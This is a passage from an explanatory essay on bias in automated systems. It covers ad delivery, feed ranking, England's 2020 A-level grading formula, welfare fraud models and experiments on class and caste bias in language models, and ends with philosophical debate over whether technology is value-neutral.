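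Switching the system on also cut the number of people the adverts reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. The researchers looked more closely at the advert for the hair product, which they expected to go mainly to Black women. In four of its six tests, both groups they compared saw less of the advert. This is an example of levelling down, but with only six small tests of one product, it is hard to say how common it is.

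The system seemed to have much less effect where the settlement did not require it. When the researchers declared the hair product advert as a job or credit advert, its audience was still 55–60% Black, close to the result without the system. Meta has not published targets for those categories, so outsiders cannot tell whether it intends this result. The system did not cover college adverts, where the 2024 audit had found a racial skew.

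Imana and colleagues also tried a cruder remedy, splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In the great majority of tests, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did for the same money. This suggests that the loss of reach comes from Meta's design and that the gap can be narrowed without it. Ordinary advertisers could rarely do this themselves because they don't know the race of their audience, but Meta could do it for them with the estimates it already makes.

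### Unpaid posts: filters, crops and hidden rules

Platforms also decide how many people see ordinary posts, which do not go through an auction, and they have sometimes deliberately favoured some users over others. In March 2020 The Intercept published internal TikTok documents with instructions for moderators to keep certain people's videos out of the For You feed, where users discover accounts they do not yet follow. The reasons included an "abnormal body shape", "ugly facial looks" and signs of poverty such as a slum or a run-down house in the background. According to the documents, such videos were less attractive to new users. TikTok replied that the rules were an early attempt to prevent bullying and were no longer in use. That explanation is hard to accept for the rules about housing, because the reason given in the documents is commercial. The number of videos moderators held back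 is unknown.

Filters for abusive language can hide one group's posts more often than another's even when no rule requires it. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues examined the datasets that researchers use to train these filters. Models trained on them were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive when its author was African American. Much of the bias came from the target variable, which was the judgement of people paid to read tweets out of context. Such readers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in African American English. The study shows how bias can arise in models trained on public data, but not how many posts platforms remove because of it, since the major platforms do not publish their filters' error rates by dialect.

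Twitter was unusual in publishing tests of its own software. In 2020 users noticed that its automatic photo cropping, which used a model that predicted where people would look, often seemed to cut out Black faces and keep white ones. Twitter's researchers Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra tested the model on pairs of faces in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They found a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people and an 8% departure in favour of women over men. These gaps were much smaller than the examples shared by users had suggested. Twitter nonetheless began to show standard photographs uncropped in its phone app, reasoning that users should choose how their pictures appear.

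### Experiments on political amplification

Twitter could also test whether its ranking favoured a political side. When it introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it left a random group of about 1% of users with posts in chronological order. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), by Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, compared how far politicians' tweets travelled in the two groups. In Canada, ranking increased the reach of the Liberals by 43% and of the Conservatives by 167%. The mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied, with Germany as the exception.

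Users were assigned to feeds at random, so the ranking must have caused the difference, though the study could not show how. Twitter's engineers need not have favoured conservatives, since a formula that rewards replies and shares will help whichever party's posts attract more of them. The ranking was not neutral in effect compared with a chronological feed, which itself favours people who post often.

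Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022. That November the company dismissed most of the team that did this kind of research, and outsiders have since had to run their own experiments. For *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the time-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news organisations. People who switched to it from the time-ordered feed moved towards conservative positions on some questions, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, but did not change which party they identified with. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect in the other direction, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through the ranked feed.

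*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Andrew Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports a different result from an experiment that Meta helped to run. The researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a time-ordered feed for three months around the 2020 US election. This changed what the users saw and cut the time they spent on the platforms, but had no significant effect on their political attitudes. The finding fits the null result on X for people who switched the ranking off. Neither result is much evidence of what happens when someone first gets a ranked feed.

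Researchers can also change the ranking without a platform's permission. For *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 US election campaign. Showing people fewer posts hostile to democracy and to the other party over ten days warmed their feelings towards that party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

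These experiments concern politics, which outsiders can study because politicians and news organisations are public and their leanings are known. An equivalent test for race or class would compare how widely the feed shows similar posts by Black and white users, or by rich and poor ones. An outside researcher would need to know who wrote each post and how often the software evaluated it but didn't show it, whereas a browser extension records only the posts that reached its user's screen.

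## Class: the least measured of the three

An auditor who wants to compare posts, applicants or borrowers by class must first define class. In *Impoverished Language Technology*, Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy (2024) report that researchers most often use income, education and occupation. Income is the money a person receives now. Occupation indicates standing as well as pay, and education can help a person gain both. Family background, meaning what a person's parents earned, did and owned, differs from the other three because nobody can change it.

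These measures often rank the same person differently. A self-employed plumber may earn more than a university lecturer, so the plumber would rank higher in a test that varies income but lower in one that varies education. A newly qualified doctor from a poor family may have a prestigious job but no savings. The Great British Class Survey combined money, social contacts and cultural tastes, and sorted 160,000 respondents into seven classes, from an "elite" to a "precariat". Other researchers show people a ladder and ask which rung they think they stand on.

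Cercas Curry and colleagues estimate that recording class accurately takes at least four questions, some of them intrusive, whereas race or gender takes one. Many researchers therefore use a single proxy instead. Their survey found only 20 papers on language technology that dealt with socio-economic status, and one inferred it from restaurant prices. Employers rarely ask applicants about their savings or their parents' jobs. Bakker and colleagues could compare credit scores by parents' income only because they had access to tax data.

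The law gives organisations little reason to collect more data on class. The main US federal law on job discrimination covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not class. Federal credit law comes closer by forbidding lenders to discriminate against people because their income comes from public assistance. The nine characteristics protected by Britain's Equality Act 2010 do not include class. The European Convention on Human Rights mentions "social origin" and "property", but only in connection with the other rights it guarantees. In the United States, someone who objects to a rule that burdens poor people usually has to show that it also burdens a protected group, as the attorney general of Massachusetts alleged in the Earnest case.

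### When ability to pay is a fair question

Some sorting by money is unavoidable. Suppose a woman takes home £1,600 a month and spends £1,300 on rent, food and existing debts. A lender that refuses her a loan with repayments of £450 a month is turning her down because she is poor, and poor applicants will fail this check far more often than rich ones. But repayment is what the contract asks of her, and granting the loan would probably leave her worse off. (A lender can still misjudge someone like her if her credit file is thin.)

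Now suppose she applies for a job as a bookkeeper, and the employer's software marks her down because she lives in an area with cheap rents. Her rent has no bearing on how well she keeps accounts. Perhaps people from such areas have left the firm sooner in the past, so her address helps a little with prediction. Marking her down would still be hard to defend, because the employer would be judging her by what her neighbours did, and she could not afford to move without the salary she is applying for.

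Exam grades should be an easier case, since family money is no part of what they certify.

### England's 2020 A-level grades

A-levels are the exams that most English university applicants take at 18. The government cancelled them on 18 March 2020 because of the coronavirus. Each pupil would instead get the grade they would most likely have achieved, according to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) by Ofqual, the exams regulator.

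Teachers sent in a proposed grade for each pupil and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. In larger classes, Ofqual's formula ignored the proposed grades and used only the ranking. It first predicted what share of a school's pupils would get each grade in a subject:

predicted share = C + r × (q − p)

C is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years. The formula then allows for differences in ability, using GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. It takes the share of this year's pupils who would normally get the grade, given their GCSE results (q), subtracts the equivalent figure for the school's earlier pupils (p), and multiplies the difference by the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results are on record (r).

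Take a class of 20 at a school where 20% of earlier pupils got an A or A* in the subject. GCSE results suggest 30% for this year's class and 25% for the earlier ones, and every pupil has GCSE results:

0.20 + 1 × (0.30 − 0.25) = 0.25

Five pupils get an A or A*. If the teacher proposed eight, the pupils ranked sixth to eighth get a B, however good their work was. An outstanding pupil at a school with a weak record could lose a grade because earlier pupils there had done badly.

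This method makes little sense for a class of four, because the results of a few earlier pupils reveal almost nothing about how the next ones will do. Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' grades where a school's entry in a subject averaged five or fewer pupils. Between five and fifteen, it combined the teachers' grades with the formula, and above fifteen it used the formula alone.

Keeping the teachers' grades was a considerable advantage. Teachers had proposed an A or A* for about 38% of entries, compared with the 25% that received one in 2019. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, a later official study, found some indication that teachers had been slightly more generous to small groups. Private schools have more small classes, particularly in subjects such as Latin and music, while further education colleges may enter a hundred students for one subject.

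| Type of school | Change in share of A and A* grades, 2019 to 2020, under the formula |
|---|---|
| Private schools | +4.7 points |
| Comprehensives | +2.0 points |
| Academies | +1.7 points |
| Selective state schools | +1.2 points |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | +0.3 points |

Private schools gained more than twice as many percentage points as comprehensives, but they started at about 44% and comprehensives at about 20%, so both rose by roughly a tenth in relative terms. The colleges more clearly lost out, since they gained almost nothing.

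The figures by pupils' background show a smaller gap than the public argument suggested. Teachers proposed a C or better for 85.0% of entries by pupils in the most deprived group, and the formula cut that to 74.6%, a fall of 10.4 points. In the least deprived group, the share fell by 8.3 points, from 89.3% to 81.0%. But Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that pupils of higher socio-economic status lost more A and A* grades than lower-status pupils. These groups were based on an index of child poverty in each pupil's neighbourhood, so a poor child in a prosperous area could count as well-off.

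Ofqual compared the gaps between groups with those of earlier years and concluded that its process had introduced no bias. That comparison treats the existing gaps as the standard, and it cannot show whether the best pupil at a weak school was graded unfairly. The formula was meant to be neutral and applied the same class-size thresholds to every school, but their effect depended on how many small classes a school could afford.

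Pupils received their results on 13 August. The process had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, and some pupils lost university places. After four days of protest, Ofqual gave each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, as its *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records. The reversal removed the cap on pupils at weaker schools and raised the share of A and A* grades from about 28% to 38%. The evaluation of the teachers' grades found that candidates from deprived areas had closed some of the gap with others, but grades at private schools had risen slightly more than elsewhere.

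### Software that looks for welfare fraud

Fraud-detection software for welfare payments has data only on people poor enough to claim them, so it selects by class before it scores anyone. Audits of these systems generally compare groups of claimants with one another, so they cannot show whether the state watches poor people more closely than rich ones.

Amsterdam tried unusually hard to build a fair system. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025. The city's model, Smart Check, used 15 facts about each welfare applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, to pick applications for investigation. It left out nationality and sex. In early tests it still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers largely closed that gap in testing by giving some training examples more weight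 than others. But when the city tried the corrected model on real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city dropped it.

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions used a model to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In December 2024 the Guardian reported on an internal assessment, obtained by the campaign group Public Law Project, that found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said that officials always made the final decision. It had not tested for race or sex, and it blacked out which groups came off worse. Without knowing the size of the gaps, outsiders cannot judge whether a later version has narrowed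 them.

### Language models as admissions officers and advisers

Researchers can vary class freely in an experiment, and several have done so with language models. The results go in both directions.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, created 30,000 imaginary applicants to American universities. They based the links between income, grades and activities on real statistics, then asked four small open models to admit or reject applicants at 60 universities. Two details signalled hardship directly: qualifying for an application fee waiver and being the first in the family to attend university.

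The models favoured these applicants over others with similar academic records. When the prompt included the university's acceptance rate, a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by 4.15 for Gemma, 2.42 for Mistral and 1.59 for Qwen. This would raise a 20% chance of admission to 51% with Gemma and 28% with Qwen. At the most selective universities, Gemma admitted 27% of applicants with top academic records from the poorest fifth, more than four times its rate for equally strong applicants from the richest fifth; Llama rejected almost everyone.

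Subtler signs of class worked the other way, as applicants who lived in a richer postcode area or attended a private school had a small advantage. In a further test, Nghiem and colleagues asked the models to explain their decisions. The paper's statistical estimates show that this generally made fee waivers and first-generation status matter less, although the researchers describe it as amplifying the preference for poorer applicants.

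In *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), three small models suggested lower-ranked universities to poorer students. The researchers gave the models 360 student profiles that combined three genders, three economic classes and 40 nationalities. Each student asked for three universities offering "a good chance of acceptance". The researchers scored the suggestions from 0 to 1 by their place in a world ranking, with 1 for the top university and 0 for any outside the top 1,200.

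| Average reputation score | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High-class" student | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| "Moderate-class" student | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| "Low-class" student | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

For the richest students, Mistral's scores correspond to a university ranked about 45th, and for the poorest, one ranked about 510th. Part of this gap could be sensible advice, because the prompt described class as a "financial background" and some famous universities are expensive. But the students had asked where they were likely to get in, and the basic prompt didn't mention their grades. The models seem to have treated money as a sign of academic ability, or assumed that poor students could not get financial help.

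The two studies tested models from three of the same families, so their results probably differ because of the task. A fee waiver on an American application form is a familiar sign that the applicant has overcome hardship, and admissions readers are told to take it into account. The label "low-class", with no achievements attached, gives the model little information beyond a stereotype.

An experiment with newer models supports this. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, collected 243,000 answers from six models acting as school counsellors, which rated students from 1 to 4. When told only that a student was "low-income", the models rated the student's prospects after school 0.59 points lower on average than those of "a student". They rated an "affluent" student's prospects 0.39 points higher.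 Across all the class labels, ratings differed from the neutral rating by an average of 0.31 points when the models had no other information, and by 0.08 when they also had average grades and attendance. GPT-5.2 showed the least bias overall, and Grok 4.1 Fast showed the largest gap between rich and poor students.

In *SocioEval*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to choose between people from two classes without any useful information to base the choice on, such as who should get a client-facing job on a first impression of clothing. Each model answered 240 questions, and human reviewers marked each answer as biased or not. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one biased answer and Mistral's small model gave 81, or 33.75%. Reviewers marked 25% of answers to questions about lifestyle as biased, compared with 2% for questions about education.

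Kumar and colleagues counted refusals as unbiased, and Anthropic's models refused more than 80% of the time, so the test largely measures whether a model will answer. They do not report which class the biased answers favoured. They conclude that bias is greatest between distant classes, but their figures show more bias between the upper and upper-middle classes (18.9%) than between the upper and working classes (10.6%). They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety tools.

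A model can also recognise class without acting on it. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, used Chilean surnames, some associated with the country's elite. Given only a person's surname, eight models divided 100 points between possible schools or universities. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave high-status institutions 62 more points when the surname was elite than when it was common. Yet when the models scored matched candidates for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid, elite surnames made almost no difference. In five models, including Gemini, the effect was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Each candidate's file contained four relevant facts, which may be why the surname mattered so little.

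None of these experiments tests how software handles the speech of different classes. Cercas Curry and Talat (2024), in *Classist Tools*, labelled 95,000 lines of film dialogue by the speaker's class and found that speech recognition and other language tools worked less well for lower-class speech. Actors' scripted lines are an imperfect substitute for real speech, but a voice interview could disadvantage a working-class applicant in the same way, even if the software scored every transcript fairly.

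### Caste

Caste is the hereditary ranking of families in South Asia, and a surname often reveals it. Indian law forbids discrimination by caste, whereas most law on class does not forbid discrimination.

*Sima AIunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026) took 200 real profiles from an Indian matrimonial website, changed the caste and income in each, and asked five models to rate the matches. In nearly every model, ratings fell as the distance between the partners' castes grew, and Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, received an extra penalty. When GPT-5-nano rated grooms for a Brahmin woman, its score for social acceptance, out of ten, was 4.1 points lower for a Dalit than for a Brahmin with the same profile. Moving from the highest income bracket to the lowest lowered a groom's score by only about half a point.

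The models had to answer from the point of view of someone of a stated caste "from a traditional family", so a low score could be a correct prediction that such a family would object. The result would still matter on a matchmaking site, where repeating the prejudice helps to enforce it, but it does not show that the same models would reject a Dalit job applicant.

Evidence on caste bias in hiring is mixed. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) varied the surnames on résumés and found little or no caste bias in four models. They cite one earlier study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, and another, using Indian interview transcripts, that found no significant effect.

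### Poor Black women and the limits of separate checks

Audits by race and sex can also miss a gap that involves class. Suppose 800 people apply for a job, 100 from each combination of race, sex and income, and the employer's software selects these numbers.

| Selected out of 100 | Better-off | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 50 | 50 |
| White women | 50 | 50 |
| Black men | 50 | 50 |
| Black women | 50 | 30 |

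The selection rate is 45% for Black applicants and 50% for white applicants, so the impact ratio is 0.90. The ratio is also 0.90 for women compared with men and for poor applicants compared with better-off ones, so all three pass the four-fifths rule. The ratio for Black women as a group is exactly 0.80, which just passes, but for poor Black women it is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60, which fails.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named this problem intersectionality in 1989. Her examples included a lawsuit against General Motors, which had hired no Black women before 1964 and later laid off its newest workers first. The court would not let Black women combine their claims of race and sex discrimination, and the company could point out that it had employed women, though those women were white. *Gender Shades* found the same kind of gap in face software.

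In hiring models, an average can hide differences between overlapping groups. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested ten language models and found that 17.3% of applicants were rejected by all of them after post-training, up from 5.6% before it. Across groups defined by more than one trait, that share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. *Fair Models in Credit* (2023) argues that lending audits should also check combinations of traits, and gives a poor Black woman as an example of someone single-trait checks may overlook.

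Few organisations could run the check in the table. If a fifth of an employer's 1,000 applicants are Black, half of those are women and a quarter of those women are poor, the group has only 25 people. With so few, the employer could distinguish only a very large gap from chance. The employer would also have to ask all 1,000 applicants about their income.

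## The argument that technology is neutral, premise by premise

Many people who call software neutral accept that it can produce gaps like those described so far, but argue that the software itself is not the source of the bias. Some say values belong only to a tool's users. Others point out that a learning procedure is mathematics, or that a model merely reflects the society its data came from.

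### Values belong to the user

Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry wrote in 2018 that "no object or algorithm is ever either good or evil in itself". Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes both and notes that people often take this view for granted but seldom argue for it. An exception is the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who defended the value-neutrality thesis at length in 2014. It concerns technological artifacts, meaning objects that people make to do a job. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's argument roughly as follows:

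1. If an artifact contains values in any interesting sense, people must be able to find them by examining it.
2. Nobody can find values by examining an artifact.
3. Therefore artifacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

To support the second premise, Pitt imagines the blueprint of a bridge whose builder supposedly made it low out of racism. Someone looking for the racism in the blueprint can point only to the number for the bridge's clearance. The blueprint also gives many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks any of them as expressing a value. He adds that people disagree about what an object stands for. The football stadium at Virginia Tech may mean prestige to the university's president and a professional career to the players.

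Pitt defines a value as an endorsement of some state of affairs that motivates people to act. Miller objects that this definition comes close to assuming that technology is neutral, since a material such as concrete cannot endorse anything. Heyndels adds that a value such as fairness is the thing people endorse, not their act of endorsing it. Under that more common definition, whether an artifact can embody a value remains an open question.

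Miller also argues that a value can be present without being noticeable. For example, bars that divide a bench into single seats stop homeless people from lying down, but most passers-by never think about what the bars are for. Heyndels is not convinced that Miller has refuted Pitt's first premise. An investigator might well find a value that passers-by miss.

Both philosophers reject the second premise, for different reasons. Heyndels argues that Pitt treats an artifact as a mere physical object, fully described by its materials and measurements. But an artifact also has a function, which people can discover by observation, as biologists do with organs. Miller proposes that an artifact embodies a value if it needs certain features to perform a value-laden function well and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. This test can be hard to apply. The bars on the bench, for example,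 might also help elderly people stand up.

Some software passes the test more clearly than any bench. Anyone who read the admissions program at St George's could find its penalty for a non-European name, whose only function was to copy the selectors. A model with thousands of learned weights is harder to read, but an auditor can change one input at a time and see how the score changes. This shows the input's effect, which may or may not express anyone's values.

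Pitt could still say that the program contained values only in the trivial sense that every human decision does. Miller replies that values built into technology outlast the decisions behind them, and often the people who made those decisions. In 2016, the US government was still using 1970s computers with 8-inch floppy disks to control its nuclear arsenal. Organisations hesitate to replace such systems because nobody remembers why each part of the code is there. But durability varies, since an employer can change the cut-off in its hiring software in a minute but could not alter a bridge that quickly.

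### Winner's two claims and Robert Moses's bridges

Pitt's bridge comes from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), an essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner argues that the design or arrangement of a technology can settle a dispute in a community, giving some people an advantage over others. He also argues that some technologies require, or strongly favour, a particular kind of political order however people design them. An atomic bomb, for example, needs a strict chain of command.

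Winner's best-known example for the claim about design comes from Robert Caro's *The Power Broker* (1974), a biography of the New York official Robert Moses. In the 1920s Moses began building parkways, landscaped roads for pleasure driving, that took motorists to Jones Beach on Long Island. According to Caro, Moses had the bridges over these roads built too low for buses, so that poor and Black New Yorkers without cars could not easily reach the beach.

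Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to two conversations Caro had decades later. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick and found a clearance of eleven feet at the kerb instead of fourteen.

Joerges offers ordinary explanations for the low bridges. American parkways barred buses and lorries anyway, with apparently only one exception, near Washington, and higher bridges would have cost much more. People without cars could also reach Long Island's beaches by rail or on the island's many ordinary roads. Joerges calls the story "counterfactual" and shows that it changed as scholars retold it. But in a reply to critics, *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), Joerges denied having set out to disprove Winner's account.

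Later measurements give the story some support. In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella, who had always doubted it, compared 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (Braverman, 2017) quotes average clearances of 2.73 metres on Moses's parkway and 3.08 and 3.13 metres on two of the others. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* adds that four of the bridges were less than eight feet (2.44 metres) high.

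Campanella concluded that Shapiro had probably told the truth. The historian Kenneth Jackson disagrees. In an email quoted in History News Network's *Fact Check*, an extract from a Washington Post article, Jackson wrote that "Caro is wrong" and that the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design had attributed their height to cost.

The measurements show that Moses's bridges were unusually low but not why. The ban on buses does not rule out a racist motive either, because a later official could lift a ban much more easily than raise 20 bridges. Moses's prejudice is better documented than his reasons for the bridges. Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, which reproduces the opening of Campanella's article, mentions elaborate attempts to discourage non-white visitors from using certain parks and pools, though Moses also gave Harlem one of the best public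 pools of the 1930s.

Winner's claim about design does not depend on the bridges or on anyone's intentions. The same essay describes a tomato harvester developed at the University of California. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and Winner cites an estimate that mechanisation had eliminated 32,000 jobs by the end of the 1970s. Nobody had plotted this. In such cases, Winner wrote, "the technological deck has been stacked long in advance". Miller gives the similar example of the New York subway, where stairs and narrow platforms keep many disabled people out. Rebuilding it for them would now be close to impossible.

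Pitt holds that artifacts cannot embody values. Heyndels points out, in Winner's favour, that even an invented case would be a counterexample, such as an official who built low bridges to keep Black people off a beach. But an invented case is not evidence of how often real designers do such things.

Winner's other claim, that some technologies favour a political order, is harder to apply to scoring software. A vendor such as pymetrics can concentrate decisions that many separate recruiters used to make, but the technology does not require this, since an employer could build its own model.

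### Effects, values and responsibility

Defenders of neutrality can accept that the tomato harvester had effects and reply that effects are not values, since a landslide that blocks a road also leaves some people worse off. They can even accept that a low bridge expressed Moses's prejudice and still insist that only Moses was responsible for it. Pitt writes that "you can't blame the machine" and worries that talk of values in machines gives people an excuse for what they choose to do.

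The distinction is sound, but it answers a claim that Winner's argument does not need. A technology can have unequal effects that express no one's values, and even one that expresses its makers' values need not be responsible for anything. The St George's program had unequal effects and carried out the selectors' preferences, but the Commission for Racial Equality found against the school rather than the program.

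Miller points out that calling technology neutral can also serve as an excuse. Arms dealers say they merely supply tools. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and later armaments minister, claimed to have dealt only with technical matters. Birhane reports a related complaint from some critics, who think the phrase "algorithmic bias" makes harm look like an accidental fault in a machine and so draws attention away from the people and institutions behind it.

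Pitt's view fits general-purpose tools fairly well. A spreadsheet can sort employees by age or add up a charity's accounts, and its maker has little influence over which. Heyndels notes that critics of the neutrality thesis can accept such cases, because they need to show only that some artifacts embody values. A free library of machine-learning code resembles the spreadsheet, but the developer of a trained model that recommends applicants for one job at one company has already decided what the model is for and what counts as a good result.

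### Mathematics has no politics

In January 2019 the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that algorithms can carry over racial inequities because human beings make them. The journalist Ryan Saavedra scoffed on Twitter at the idea that algorithms, "which are driven by math", could be racist. A fuller version of this argument would be:

1. A learning procedure is a mathematical method for finding the rule that makes the fewest errors on a set of examples.
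2. The correctness of a mathematical result does not depend on anyone's values.
3. Therefore the rule that the procedure finds does not depend on anyone's values.

The second premise is true. The proof that some measures of fairness conflict, for instance, is equally valid for a socialist and a conservative. The weak point is the phrase "fewest errors". In practice, a learning procedure minimises a loss function, a formula that assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake. Mathematics can show how to minimise the total penalty but not how large each penalty should be. Counting every error equally is also a choice, and it tends to favour the majority.

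The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general point about science in 1953, in what philosophers now call the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Miller gives the example of a new, cheaper way to cast concrete ceilings. Scientists who care most about safety will demand more evidence that it is safe than those who care most about cutting costs, and no amount of data can show which group has set the right standard.

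### Choosing a cut-off for interviews

Rudner's point applies directly to hiring software. Suppose a model gives each applicant a probability of being suitable for a job, and the probabilities are accurate. The employer can make two kinds of mistake. Interviewing an unsuitable person wastes staff time, at a cost of W. Rejecting a suitable person loses a good candidate, at a cost of M. If p is the applicant's chance of being suitable, an interview is worthwhile when the expected cost of rejecting exceeds the expected cost of interviewing:

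p × M > (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to p > W ÷ (W + M)

Say there are 1,000 applicants. The model gives 300 of them a 10% chance of being suitable, 300 a 20% chance, 250 a 40% chance and 150 an 80% chance, so 310 are suitable. A wasted interview costs £100.

| Cost of rejecting a suitable applicant | Cut-off | Interviewed | Unsuitable people interviewed | Suitable people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
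| £100 | 50% | 150 | 30 | 190 |
| £300 | 25% | 400 | 180 | 90 |
| £500 | 17% | 700 | 420 | 30 |

The model and its predictions are the same in every row. A cut-off of 50% is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad, even though it may look like a neutral midpoint.

The employer must also decide whose costs to count. Suppose losing a suitable candidate costs the firm £300, which gives a cut-off of 25%. If the firm also counts the candidate's own loss, at £200, the cut-off drops to 17%, and the firm interviews 60 more suitable people and 240 more unsuitable ones. Whether to count the applicant's loss is a moral question, and a firm that keeps the software's default setting answers it without noticing.

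An employer's choice of cut-off score can matter more to one group than another. Suitable applicants with thin records tend to get middling scores, as good borrowers with thin credit files do, so their chances depend heavily on where the cut-off is set.

### Could the engineer just report the probability?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the classic reply to Rudner in 1956. He argued that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. On this view, the developer of hiring software reports that an applicant has a 37% chance of being suitable, and values enter only when the employer, who bears the consequences of any mistakes, sets the cut-off.

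Rudner had anticipated this. He thought that someone who reports a figure of 37% has already accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports that figure. Jeffrey's supporters can answer that being fairly confident in a number is different from accepting it, and philosophers still disagree about who is right.

Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Researchers make choices that carry a risk of error before they calculate a probability. Douglas discusses studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists examined slides of rats' livers for tumours. Other experts who later examined the same slides counted different numbers of tumours, because some of the growths were borderline. Counting every borderline growth as a tumour lowers the risk of missing a danger but raises the risk that the authorities will regulate a harmless substance.

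A developer of hiring software has to label past employees as suitable or unsuitable, and some cases are borderline. For example, a woman might have done excellent work but left after eight months to look after a parent. If the developer labels her unsuitable, the model will give a lower score to applicants who resemble her. The same applicant might have a 37% chance of being suitable under that definition and a 45% chance under one that counts the woman as suitable, and the employer sees only one figure.

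Gregor Betz, who defended the value-free ideal in 2013, recommends that scientists hedge by stating their uncertainty and asserting only what is beyond reasonable doubt. The developer could report both figures and explain the two definitions. That works well for one or two important choices, and it would improve most hiring software. But a developer may make hundreds of choices, and an employer with thousands of applicants wants a single ranking. Jeffrey's division of labour is therefore possible in principle, but it requires far more disclosure than employers normally get.

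### Johnson's extension to algorithms

Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that a learning program could not be free of values even under ideal conditions, with no prejudiced engineers and no data that record past injustice. Johnson bases this partly on inductive risk and partly on underdetermination, which means the evidence is compatible with more than one conclusion.

Suppose all of a firm's successful employees had a degree and a driving licence, and all of its unsuccessful ones had neither. A rule based on degrees and a rule based on licences fit these records equally well, but they give different results for an applicant who has a degree and no licence. A learning program therefore needs a built-in preference, such as one for simpler rules, to choose between rules that fit the same data.

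Feminist philosophers of science, notably Helen Longino, have argued that such preferences are not neutral. A preference for simplicity, for example, favours using one formula for everyone, which may overlook how a minority differs. The college admissions simulation described earlier fits this worry, since its single formula misranked Black applicants.

Johnson concludes that people who look for values only in the data and the final decisions overlook choices inside the program. Johnson interprets the COMPAS dispute as a new version of the old argument about inductive risk. ProPublica and Northpointe examined the same scores but disagreed about which errors mattered.

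An engineer might reply, often rightly, that new data can settle which rule is better and that preferring the more accurate one is not political. Data on a few employees with degrees but no licences would soon show which of the two rules above is more accurate. But accuracy can't settle the choice between two models that are equally accurate and make their mistakes about different people, like the two lending models in the discussion of fairness measures.

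The engineer has a stronger case about the word "political", because setting a cut-off at 25% or preferring a simple formula does not support any party. Rudner, Douglas and Johnson show that people cannot build such systems without making value judgements. How much those judgements matter and whether they favour one social group are separate questions that have to be answered for each system.

### The model as a mirror

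The argument that a model only mirrors society runs like this:

1. A model learns the patterns in its data and adds nothing to them.
2. The data record society as it is.
3. Therefore any bias in the model belongs to society.

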